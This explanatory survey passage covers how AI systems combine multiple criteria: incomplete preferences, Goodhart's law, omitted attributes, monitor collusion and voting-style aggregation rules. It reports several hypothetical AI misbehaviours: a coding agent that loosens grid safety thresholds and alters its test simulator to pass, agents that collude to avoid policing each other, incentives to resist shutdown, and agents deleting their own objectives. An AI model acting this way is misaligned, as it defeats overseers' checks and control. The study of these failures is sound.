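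Under a second rule, the agent remembers what it has given up. It may swap unranked options freely but never accepts one that is worse than something it gave up earlier. Having traded X+ for Y, it refuses X. This rule allows more movement, but it makes the agent's choice depend on its past. Two assistants can hold the same draft, Y, and get the same offer, X, yet only the one that didn't give up X+ to get Y may accept. That is odd, but not obviously irrational. A more practical worry is that the protection disappears if the system loses its record, for example when a new conversation begins.

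In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a co-author, Wentworth withdrew his earlier defence. The new argument is that an agent that keeps what it has misses gains by its own standards. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to hold X and be offered Y, or to hold Y and be offered X+. The candid member vetoes the first offer and the kind member vetoes the second, so the committee ends with X or Y equally often, an average of 4.0 for each member. If the two members agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, the committee ends with Y or X+ equally often. The candid member's average rises to 4.175 and the kind member's to 4.075. If one offer is more common than the other, the members can apply the agreement with a probability chosen so that Y turns up as often as before and the only change is from X to X+.

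After this agreement the committee behaves as if it ranked X+ first, Y second and X third. Any single weight on candour between about 0.47 and 0.5 gives the same order. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that agents with such incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent has little reason to interfere if it has no preference between being switched off now and later, and a small advantage on one side does not create one. An agent that completes its preferences could lose this property.

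Wentworth and his co-author say that their argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. The agent must also be able to bind its later choices, which a designer might prevent. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the assistant a reason to act as if candour had a weight of 0.48, but no reason to believe that this weight measures how much candour matters.

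### Sending hard choices to people

Chang advises a person facing options on a par to commit to one of them. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), for example, she says that once she has committed to becoming a philosopher, the commitment itself gives her more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer.

Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. The argument is that machine learning trains a system to improve a single number, and no single number represents options that are on a par. A system also cannot discover the number by watching people choose. If Alice finds pie and sorbet on a par and takes the pie, she had no preference until she chose, so it would be a mistake to make the usual inference that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet.

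The point about watching people is good and applies directly to reward models, which learn from people's choices. The claim about machine learning is too broad, since multi-objective methods can keep a list of scores and leave options unranked. Goodman also infers that mathematical definitions of fairness are on a par because they conflict, but the conflict shows only that a designer can't satisfy them all. One of them may still be better for a given purpose. Goodman mentions a related attempt by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz to apply Chang's ideas. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* looks to "sociotechnical commitments", meaning commitments by the people around a system as well as in its design.

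Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's project to redesign AI systems. In her design, a hiring system would rank candidates where it could and flag a hard choice when two were on a par. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most, and its answer would both settle the case and change the algorithm for later candidates. The team, which includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine, is also building an app that uses a language model to guide people through their own hard choices. The project lasts one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it is a long way from testing the idea in a working system.

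In the poem example, such a system would report that it could not rank X+ and Y. If the person in charge committed to candour, an engineer could remove all weights below 0.48, and X+ would rank above Y. The same change would put (7, 3) ahead of (3, 6.5), a pair nobody had looked at. A commitment made over one case can therefore decide many others, so people need to know what else their answer will change.

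A committee that decides unranked pairs might also have to do so very often. If both scores were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10, allowing any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would leave about 24% of random pairs unranked, and allowing only weights from 0.45 to 0.55 would leave about 7%. Real scores will behave differently, but a busy chat assistant could hardly send even 7% of its choices to a committee.

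### Whether a machine can recognize a hard choice

Wang doubts that current AI agents can identify hard choices, and calls this the *Identification Problem*. Agents that maximize a weighted sum rank every pair of options or declare a tie, so they never mark a choice as hard. Agents that find the Pareto front leave too many pairs unranked. In Wang's example, they fail to rank preventing the Holocaust against having a piece of cake, a choice nobody finds hard.

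Flagging pairs whose totals are close does not fix this, as the table shows. At a weight of 0.5, X+ leads both X and Y by 0.25. Its lead over X holds under every admissible weight and its lead over Y does not, but a system given only the totals cannot tell the two cases apart. A 50–50 split between two actions is no better a guide, as Wang points out, because the system may lack information or may rate the actions as equal.

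Language models complicate the argument, since they can explain why a choice is hard. Wang replies that they are predicting what a person would write, not weighing objectives. Training them to label hard choices also raises a data problem, because the record of a choice doesn't show how the person made it. Somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked at random, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. Asking people to mark options as incommensurable would help only if they could tell incommensurability apart from indifference and uncertainty.

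Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. This design applies the multi-utility model and closely resembles Wentworth's committee. Wang does not test the concept, but it suggests that the Identification Problem is a limit of particular designs rather than of machines in general.

In this design, reward models with different weights would rank (6, 2) and (6.01, 1.99) differently, so the agent would report a hard choice over a difference nobody would notice. It therefore needs some tolerance for trivial differences. Someone also has to choose the range of weights, perhaps after asking the public, and that choice determines which conflicts the agent refers to a person. If the range started at 0.48 instead of 0.3, the agent would choose X+ over Y without asking anyone.

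Even an agent that recognized hard choices would face what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option by deliberating, as Sartre's student might by deciding what sort of person to be, rather than tossing a coin. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its own objectives as people do, since systems that adjust their rewards still follow rules that humans wrote. It is also doubtful that anyone should want such an agent, because it may settle a trade-off by rewriting its objectives in ways its developers would reject, and because people may want to decide some trade-offs themselves.

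That leaves asking a person or picking arbitrarily, and the choice often depends on how much time there is. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice to the driver, because that would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. Engineers instead combine safety, comfort and progress in a weighted sum and adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests. According to Wang, no one claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgment.

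## Whether more criteria protect against over-optimisation

Even well-chosen weights do not guarantee that a combined score stays reliable once a system is optimised heavily for it. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. Several central banks had picked a monetary measure with a stable relationship to inflation and made it a target, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. *Goodhart's law* is best known in a later wording by Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that training a model means improving a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

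One of their examples is a waiting-time target for emergency departments in English hospitals in the 2000s. To meet it, some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

The damage depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are very rare, and a higher score still tends to mean a better result. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than superb results, and $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated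 among the top scores. Pushing for an even higher score then makes the result worse.

Several measures of the same goal can protect against over-optimisation, depending on how a developer combines them. Suppose three reward models all score answers too high, each by more than $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$. A single error above 30 makes the average of the three more than 10 points too high, which happens about once in 300 answers. The lowest of the three scores is more than 10 points too high only when all three errors exceed 10, which happens once in a million answers if the errors are independent. Reward models trained on the same people's judgments probably share many errors, so using the lowest score would protect less in practice.

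### One attribute left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that omits some of what a person values. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. A robot gets a *proxy*, a reward based on only $J$ of the attributes, and keeps increasing that reward as far as the resources allow.

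Theorem 1 of "Consequences of Misaligned AI" applies to any continuous proxy that always rises when one of its attributes rises. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. Reweighting the rewarded attributes does not change this result.

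An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, so Theorem 2 concerns when the person ends up worse off. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy of this kind can do unlimited damage. More exactly, for any $u$, however low, and any omitted attribute, utility ends at $u$ or below if that attribute's minimum is low enough. (If the world never settles, utility keeps falling back to about that level.)

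Their example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The figures below are calculated from this example, with every attribute's minimum set at zero. A robot that gets equal reward for $J$ attributes raises each to $10/\sqrt{J}$ and leaves the rest at zero, so utility is $10\sqrt{J}$. That is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four.

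Now suppose the feed starts at (4, 4, 5, 5), which is worth 18. Every incomplete reward ends in a loss, even one that covers three of the four attributes. The loss comes late, though. If the reward covers revenue and engagement, and the robot uses up spare resources before taking equally from the other two attributes, the feed passes through these states:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
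|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Spare resources gone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

With only two criteria, the feed reaches the best possible state and then moves away from it. The last step raises the reward by about 0.1 but lowers utility by almost 2 points. A designer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

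The minimum of zero limits the damage here. As an example of what Theorem 2 allows, suppose instead that an attribute at level $s$ uses $e^s$ units of a budget of 4, so that lowering it always frees some resources. Utility is highest, at 0, when all four attributes are at 0. If the reward covers only three of them, the robot pushes the fourth to its minimum. The other three can gain at most 0.86 points in total, however far the fourth falls, so if the minimum is −100, utility ends at about −99. With a hundred attributes, a budget of 100 and a reward that covers 99 of them, utility also ends at about −99. Adding criteria therefore helps when omissions are mild, but it can't make up for one potentially disastrous omission.

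The model's main assumption is that attributes compete for resources. If better answers also made the community happier, well-being could rise without being in the reward. The model also assumes that the robot optimizes to the very end, and experiments are needed to find out how far real training goes past the peak. Finally, it assumes that the reward never levels off. If revenue and engagement above 5 added nothing to the reward, the robot would have no reason to leave (5, 5, 5, 5), although the reward would be the same at (5, 5, 0, 0).

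*An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) argues that setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising where there is uncertainty, disagreement or manipulation. It recommends imitating the law, which mostly prohibits things and reacts to trouble, but makes an exception for cases where too many people push at the boundaries. This exception matters a good deal for AI, because training pushes a system towards crossing a boundary whenever the reward is higher on the other side.

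### Changing the reward along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a reward with few criteria can work if the person keeps changing it. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from it per unit of resources:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

Here $C$ measures the use of resources. In the feed example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.125, while diversity and well-being each have 0.1. Resources are worth more in the first pair, so the designer should reward revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If one attribute were at a lower level than the others, the designer would reward that one instead.

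Theorem 3 generalizes this. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any small improvement in it also improves utility, as long as the robot is *efficient*, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs for the rewarded ones. Otherwise, the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the updates. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, the person can reach the best possible state by rewarding just two attributes at a time, the most and the least sensitive.

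In this model, timely correction can replace a complete list of criteria, but to stop at the right moment, the designer of the feed has to notice when well-being becomes as valuable at the margin as revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call well-being extremely challenging to measure, which is why it was missing from the reward.

### Criteria as checks on one another

Smith and colleagues argue for giving a system many objectives from the start, so that each is a safeguard against over-optimising the others. For example, an agent that pursued only happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, but an added objective for autonomy would penalise that. They say this works if designers identify all the fundamental objectives people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not apply to that case, because they assume that the reward leaves out something people care about.

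Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, together with users' own accounts and the involvement of the people affected, and they advise against combining the metrics into a single score. One of their reasons comes from a 2009 article by Andrew Likierman in *Harvard Business Review*, which argues that gaming several metrics at once is much harder than gaming one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. The policy is sensible, but its adoption doesn't show that the firm's lawyers gamed the new criteria less. A language model in training can also try far more ways of satisfying a checklist than a lawyer can.

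The hospital case suggests that a second measure can also serve as a check. The patient survey exposed the gap in the official figures, and the hospitals were straining to meet a target for the official waiting time, not the survey result. A developer can similarly keep some criteria out of the reward and use them only to check the system. These checks lose some of their value if the developer keeps adjusting training until the system passes them, because they then become targets too.

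### The argument for a single objective

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argues against giving companies multiple objectives. He reasons that nobody can maximize in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective. On this view, a manager with many objectives effectively has none, and is also hard to hold to account, because the manager can excuse failure on one objective by pointing to success on another, such as happier staff when profits fall.

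The logical point is correct, but it calls for a single rule rather than a single criterion. A weighted sum of four scores gives a single value, and so does profit subject to a minimum for safety. The point about accountability is stronger, and it applies to a developer who lists ten criteria and decides afterwards which one to use to excuse the result. Publishing the rule and the separate scores, as Sorensen and colleagues ask, would answer most of this objection if the developer fixed the rule beforehand.

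Jensen's choice of objective is easier to dispute. He holds that, without monopoly or *externalities* (effects on outsiders, such as pollution, that prices leave out), social welfare is greatest when every firm maximizes its market value. An externality corresponds to an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, so Jensen's condition excludes the problem that several criteria are supposed to solve. In *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, Freeman, Wicks and Parmar object to a similar argument by others, that purposeful activity requires goals and so shareholder value is the only appropriate one. The premise doesn't establish which goal is appropriate or whether there should be only one.

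### Measurable tasks crowd out the rest

Another objection from economics concerns criteria that nobody can score well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, or one task with several aspects. The worker chooses a list of efforts $t$ at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer can't see the efforts, only signals that equal $\mu(t)$ on average, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha$ for each signal. Leaving aside a charge for risk that does not depend on effort, the worker then chooses $t$ to maximize

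$$\alpha^\top \mu(t) - C(t)$$

The benefit to the employer, $B(t)$, does not appear in this expression. Effort that improves $B$ without affecting any signal earns the worker nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever is on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right. When tasks compete for a worker's attention, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the others. The best contract may even be a fixed wage that ignores test scores. In the feed example, leaving the feed at its starting value of 18 corresponds to paying a fixed wage, and it gives a better result than any incomplete reward.

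The parallel is imperfect because a conscientious teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, while an untrained system learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is probably weaker optimisation, such as limiting how much training can change a language model's behaviour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies may be more useful. An employer can restrict activities that compete with an unmeasured task instead of trying to pay for the task itself. The employer can also divide the work, giving easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A developer might train one system intensively on software tests and a second, less intensively, to explain the first system's results.

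### Scales, paralysis and dropped values

Smith and colleagues admit several problems with their proposal, including calibration, since a value on a larger numerical scale can dominate the rest. They point to work that makes progress on calibration but regard the problem as unsolved. In the feed example, moderate errors are tolerable. If the reward covers all four attributes but counts revenue twice as much as each of the others, utility still ends at 18.9. If it counts revenue three times as much, utility ends at 17.3, the same as if the designer had left one attribute out. If someone enters revenue in cents instead of dollars, and so counts it a hundred times as much, utility ends at 10.3, barely better than rewarding revenue alone.

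They also concede that more objectives may make an agent harder to predict, because the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially. Seven pass-or-fail criteria already allow 128 patterns of results. Separate scores let a person see which pattern occurred, but don't by themselves predict it.

An agent with many objectives and a cautious rule might also never act, because every action harms at least one objective. Smith and colleagues reply that this paralysis may be a useful signal to ask a person. They also tested a rule that penalizes losses more than it rewards gains but still allows trade-offs. In a standard toy problem about breakable bottles, an agent with this rule found a solution faster than one that had to reach a set level of safety before it could pursue performance.

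The last problem is that an agent with strongly conflicting values might gain by deleting one of them. If kindness keeps lowering an assistant's total, removing kindness would raise it. Smith and colleagues have no settled answer. They note that agents with a single objective can also have an incentive to tamper with it, but each additional objective gives an agent one more thing to tamper with.

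### Whether objectives can collude

Designers can also give different parts of a system different objectives, so that one part checks another. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can't do something safely with one AI should not expect to do it with two. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, disagrees in *On heterogeneous objectives*. He notes that self-driving cars already have separate components for vision, control and route planning, even though nobody has precisely defined good driving.

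Christiano considers collusion the most serious objection. In his example, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 point. An agent that stops the other's theft gains 1, and the thief loses 2. If both steal and each stops the other, both score −1 for the day, and if neither interferes, both score 1. The designer hopes that they will police each other, but if they meet every day, each can let the other steal as long as the other does the same. This is difficult to prevent if the agents plan ahead, because they may find ways to coordinate that the designer never considered.

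He replies that standard training need not produce such agents. The usual method, *stochastic gradient descent*, makes small changes to a model that improve its output on the cases it encounters in training. In a simple (convex) setting, a model trained this way does about as well over time as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. If stopping a theft scores better now, training reinforces stopping it, even if the other agent retaliates later. Designers can also make the two objectives nearly opposite, so that the agents have little to gain from a deal.

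Christiano limits this defence to parts trained on immediate results. He agrees that designers should not rely on conflict between agents with long-term goals and grants that training in more complicated settings might produce such agents by accident. Training a system on the outcome of a long task weakens his argument, because the system may then benefit later from letting a fault pass now.

### How much a fixed objective would have to contain

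Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one of their hypothetical examples, a highly capable coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded on two criteria, the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Both scores look good, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has grown. A designer could add a criterion against changing the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude one by one.

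They measure how much information a safe reward must contain about what the designer really wants. Under their assumptions the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. $V^\dagger$ is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the value of maximizing a random reward. $D$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The bound is large when $p$ is small because the reward must identify many safe outcomes in case most of them are unattainable.

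Extra criteria therefore help only by adding information, and the amount needed depends heavily on the inputs to the formula. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula alone is not enough to determine which estimate is right.

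The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so someone who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. But a criterion such as "no blackouts" is useful because it covers a vast number of outcomes. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that such grouping would hardly lower the bound if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This theorem still treats the groups' values as independent of one another, and people's values are surely more regular than that.

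The reward in their model is also fixed before the agent learns about its environment. They prove that optimising even a reward with very little information can do better than acting at random if the optimisation is weak enough, much as the feed improved before it got worse. A developer cannot work out from the proof how weak the optimisation must be. They suggest continually updating the reward from the designer's feedback, but leave open when that would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

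## Rules for combining criteria and what each gives up

Developers must choose a rule for combining criteria as well as the criteria themselves, because the rule determines which compromises a system can reach. Suppose a chat assistant can explain a test result to a patient in three ways, and a developer scores each for accuracy and clarity. Explanation A is exact but unreadable (10, 0), B is readable but wrong (0, 10), and C is a rough summary that the patient can use (4, 4).

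### The compromise that no weighted sum picks

A weighted sum multiplies each score $v_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1-w$, then A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C never comes first. Yet C is Pareto-optimal among the three, because A is less clear and B is less accurate. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, in a *concave*, or inward-curving, region. *Scalar reward is not enough* cites such regions as an argument against weighted sums. The assistant gives A whenever accuracy has more than half the weight and B whenever it has less, so adjusting the weights gradually still makes it switch abruptly from one extreme to the other.

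Several other rules pick C. *Maximin* ranks options by their lowest score, the product rule multiplies the scores together, and a threshold rule might reject anything that scores below 3 on either criterion. The last two columns of the table show how each rule treats an assistant that tosses a coin between A and B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Coin toss, judged on average scores | Coin toss, judged on each outcome |
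|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights of one half | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Minimum of 3 on both | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The coin toss averages 5 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. If the developer applies the rules to average scores, the sum, maximin and the product all prefer the coin toss to C, and both options meet the minimum of 3. C is then no longer Pareto-optimal. Any lottery that gives A between 40% and 60% of the time has the same effect. But each patient gets either an unreadable explanation or a wrong one, never one that scores (5, 5). If the developer applies the rules to each outcome instead, maximin, the product and the minimum of 3 all choose C over the coin toss. This is a realistic problem for language models, which usually select their words partly at random.

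Averages work better for the delivery robot's time and fuel than for patients, because a good explanation for one patient doesn't help another who got a bad one. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke et al., 2023) compares the whole distribution of results and shows that this keeps some optimal policies that the Pareto front leaves out.

### Weights mean nothing without scales

If explanation A scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, and explanation B scores the reverse, a plain sum gives each 10 points. If someone starts marking accuracy out of 100 instead of 10, A gets 100 and B still gets 10, although neither explanation has changed. The developer can restore the tie by dividing the weight on accuracy by ten. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it weights accuracy and clarity equally unless the company also states the scales.

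The conversion is easy here because both scales run from useless to perfect. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, accept weighted sums where every objective has a monetary value, but say that designers usually have to combine quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* adds that designers rarely know precise weights in advance and may find them hard to justify. The weighted sum is attractive mainly because it is convenient. It is itself a reward when its terms are rewards, so standard training methods work on it unchanged.

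### Lexical priority and thresholds

Strict lexical priority picks A if accuracy comes first and B if clarity comes first. It never picks C, but it doesn't require putting the criteria on a common scale, because scoring accuracy out of 100 instead of 10 doesn't change the ranking.

Tercan and Prabhu study a milder version in which every criterion except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$, beyond which improvement counts for nothing. The rule replaces each of these scores with

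$$\min(v_i, \tau_i)$$

and then compares options in order of priority. If accuracy comes first with a threshold of 3, A and C both count as 3 and B counts as 0. Clarity then decides between A and C, and C wins. With a threshold of 5, A counts as 5 and C as 4, so A wins. The developer can also set the limit relative to the best available result. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller may want to arrive within 30 minutes, or at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. Some route always satisfies the second demand, but perhaps none satisfies the first.

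A plain threshold rule maximises one score subject to minimums on the others, with no order of priority. Constrained training of language models uses the same idea. If the developer requires at least 5 for both accuracy and clarity, all three explanations fail and the rule selects nothing. The ordered version still selects something, because the developer can add the requirements one at a time, most important first, and stop before adding one that would rule out every remaining option.

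Thresholds also let a small difference in score decide the result. With a minimum of 3, an explanation that scores (2.9, 10) ranks below one that scores (3, 3), although a difference of 0.1 may be a marking error. A checklist that gives credit for a group of items only if every item passes has the same weakness.

A system may also have trouble learning to follow a threshold rule. *Q-learning*, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot must arrive within 30 minutes and, within that limit, drive as smoothly as possible. At the last junction, it should take a bumpy short cut if 28 minutes have passed and the smooth road if 10 have. If its estimates depend only on the junction and not on the time elapsed, they will be the same in both cases and so wrong in at least one.

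Tercan and Prabhu find that existing versions of Q-learning with thresholds fail on a common type of task, in which the first priority is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. They propose adjusting the policy directly, with small changes that improve the most important unmet criterion while preserving the ones above it. Skalse et al., in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms converge to lexically optimal policies, but Tercan and Prabhu note that this work covers strict priority without thresholds.

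### Maximin, the product and the zero point

Maximin ranks options by

$$\min_i v_i$$

Maximin ranks options by their lowest score and ignores the rest, so (4, 4) beats (3.9, 10). It also depends on comparing levels across criteria. For example, if the scores are for accuracy and clarity, (4, 4) beats (6, 3). But if the developer marks clarity out of 100 instead of 10, the scores become (4, 40) and (6, 30), and the second option wins. Maximin makes sense only if a 4 for clarity is about as bad as a 4 for accuracy.

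The *generalised Gini* function is less extreme. Vamplew and colleagues describe it as a way to combine the utilities of different people, but the arithmetic works for criteria too. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, written $v_i^{\uparrow}$, and gives lower scores larger weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i^{\uparrow}$$

If the lower score has weight $w$ and the higher score $1-w$, A and B each get $10(1-w)$ and C gets 4, so C wins if $w$ is above 0.6. A weight of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, and a weight of 1 gives maximin. This rule assigns weights by which score is lower and which is higher, whereas a weighted sum assigns them to particular criteria.

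Economists call the product *Nash social welfare* when the scores belong to different people. Its usual formula takes a root, which does not affect the ranking:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} v_i\right)^{1/d}$$

Vamplew and colleagues cite the argument that this rule is unaffected by scale. That is true when all the scores on a criterion are multiplied by the same positive number. Marking accuracy out of 100 instead of 10, for example, makes every product of two scores ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding the same number to every score can change the ranking. If the developer adds 10, so that marks run from 10 to 20, A becomes (20, 10), with a product of 200, and C becomes (14, 14), with a product of 196, so A now beats C. A weighted sum would rank the options as before. The product therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as an answer that is worthless on that criterion, and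 scores that are never negative, since two failures at −3 would multiply to 9.

### Soft maximin against thresholds

The bottle problem mentioned in the last section comes from a set of experiments by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. Soft maximin gives priority to the lowest scores without ignoring the others. It transforms each score and adds up the results. Their most successful transformation was

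$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each further gain adds less to the total, and each further loss subtracts more. C gets 3.2 and A and B get 2.4 each, so C wins. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one criterion takes a gain of about 4.6 on another. A loss of 2 takes a gain of about 590, and a loss of 3 takes about 190 million, so the rule formally lets gains offset losses, but the gain needed soon becomes too large to achieve in practice.

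How soon depends on the scale. If the developer divides every score by ten, A beats C by 0.693 to 0.673. Near zero the function is almost a straight line, so the rule behaves much like a plain sum.

Smith and colleagues compared this rule and three related ones with a threshold rule that put safety first. Their agents learned in four small grid worlds, with one reward for performance and another for avoiding side effects. In one world, an agent could save time by walking through doors but incurred a penalty of 10 for leaving one open. The researchers ran each world with its original rewards, then with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, for a total of 36 versions.

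All the rules did about equally well by the end of training, so the comparison is about mistakes made while learning. With breakable bottles and the original rewards, soft maximin averaged 5.6 during training and the threshold rule averaged 2.6. In the world with doors, soft maximin averaged 4.3 and the threshold rule 4.5. Soft maximin outscored the threshold rule in 23 of the 36 versions, often by a small margin. It still performed well when the researchers multiplied the performance reward by 100, because its logarithm flattens large gains. When they multiplied the side-effect penalty by 100 instead, its score with breakable bottles fell to −4.3, compared with −0.2 for the threshold rule. With soft maximin, the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold but still has to choose a scale.

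The overall score in these tests was itself a weighted sum, in which avoiding one unit of side effects counted as much as 10 to 50 units of performance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting is arbitrary. The results therefore show which rule best served one trade-off, in tiny worlds with two criteria.

It doesn't take many criteria to cause the paralysis described in the last section. If each of 20 criteria independently has a 10% chance of scoring below zero for some action, there is only a 12% chance that none does. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help only if the cautious rule rules out an action the agent would have chosen using a plain sum and no other usable plan remains.

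### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A developer who cannot compare scales might ignore the size of the scores and let the criteria vote. But pairwise votes can go round in a circle, as they did with P, Q and R in the discussion of transitivity. The same happens if three criteria rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
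| Caution | Y | Z | X |
| Brevity | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time by two criteria to one, so this *majority cycle* has no overall winner. If the developer holds a knockout contest, whoever sets the order of the rounds can choose the winner. If X and Y meet first, X wins and then loses to Z, but if Y and Z meet first, Y wins and then loses to X.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of this kind has some such defect. With criteria in place of voters, his theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. No such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

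- **Pareto:** if every criterion ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always gets its way whenever it prefers one option to another.

Lexical priority satisfies the first two conditions but violates the third, because the top criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense. This is much less objectionable for criteria than for voters, because always letting safety overrule brevity doesn't in itself treat anyone unfairly. The objection does apply if each criterion represents the interests of a different group of people.

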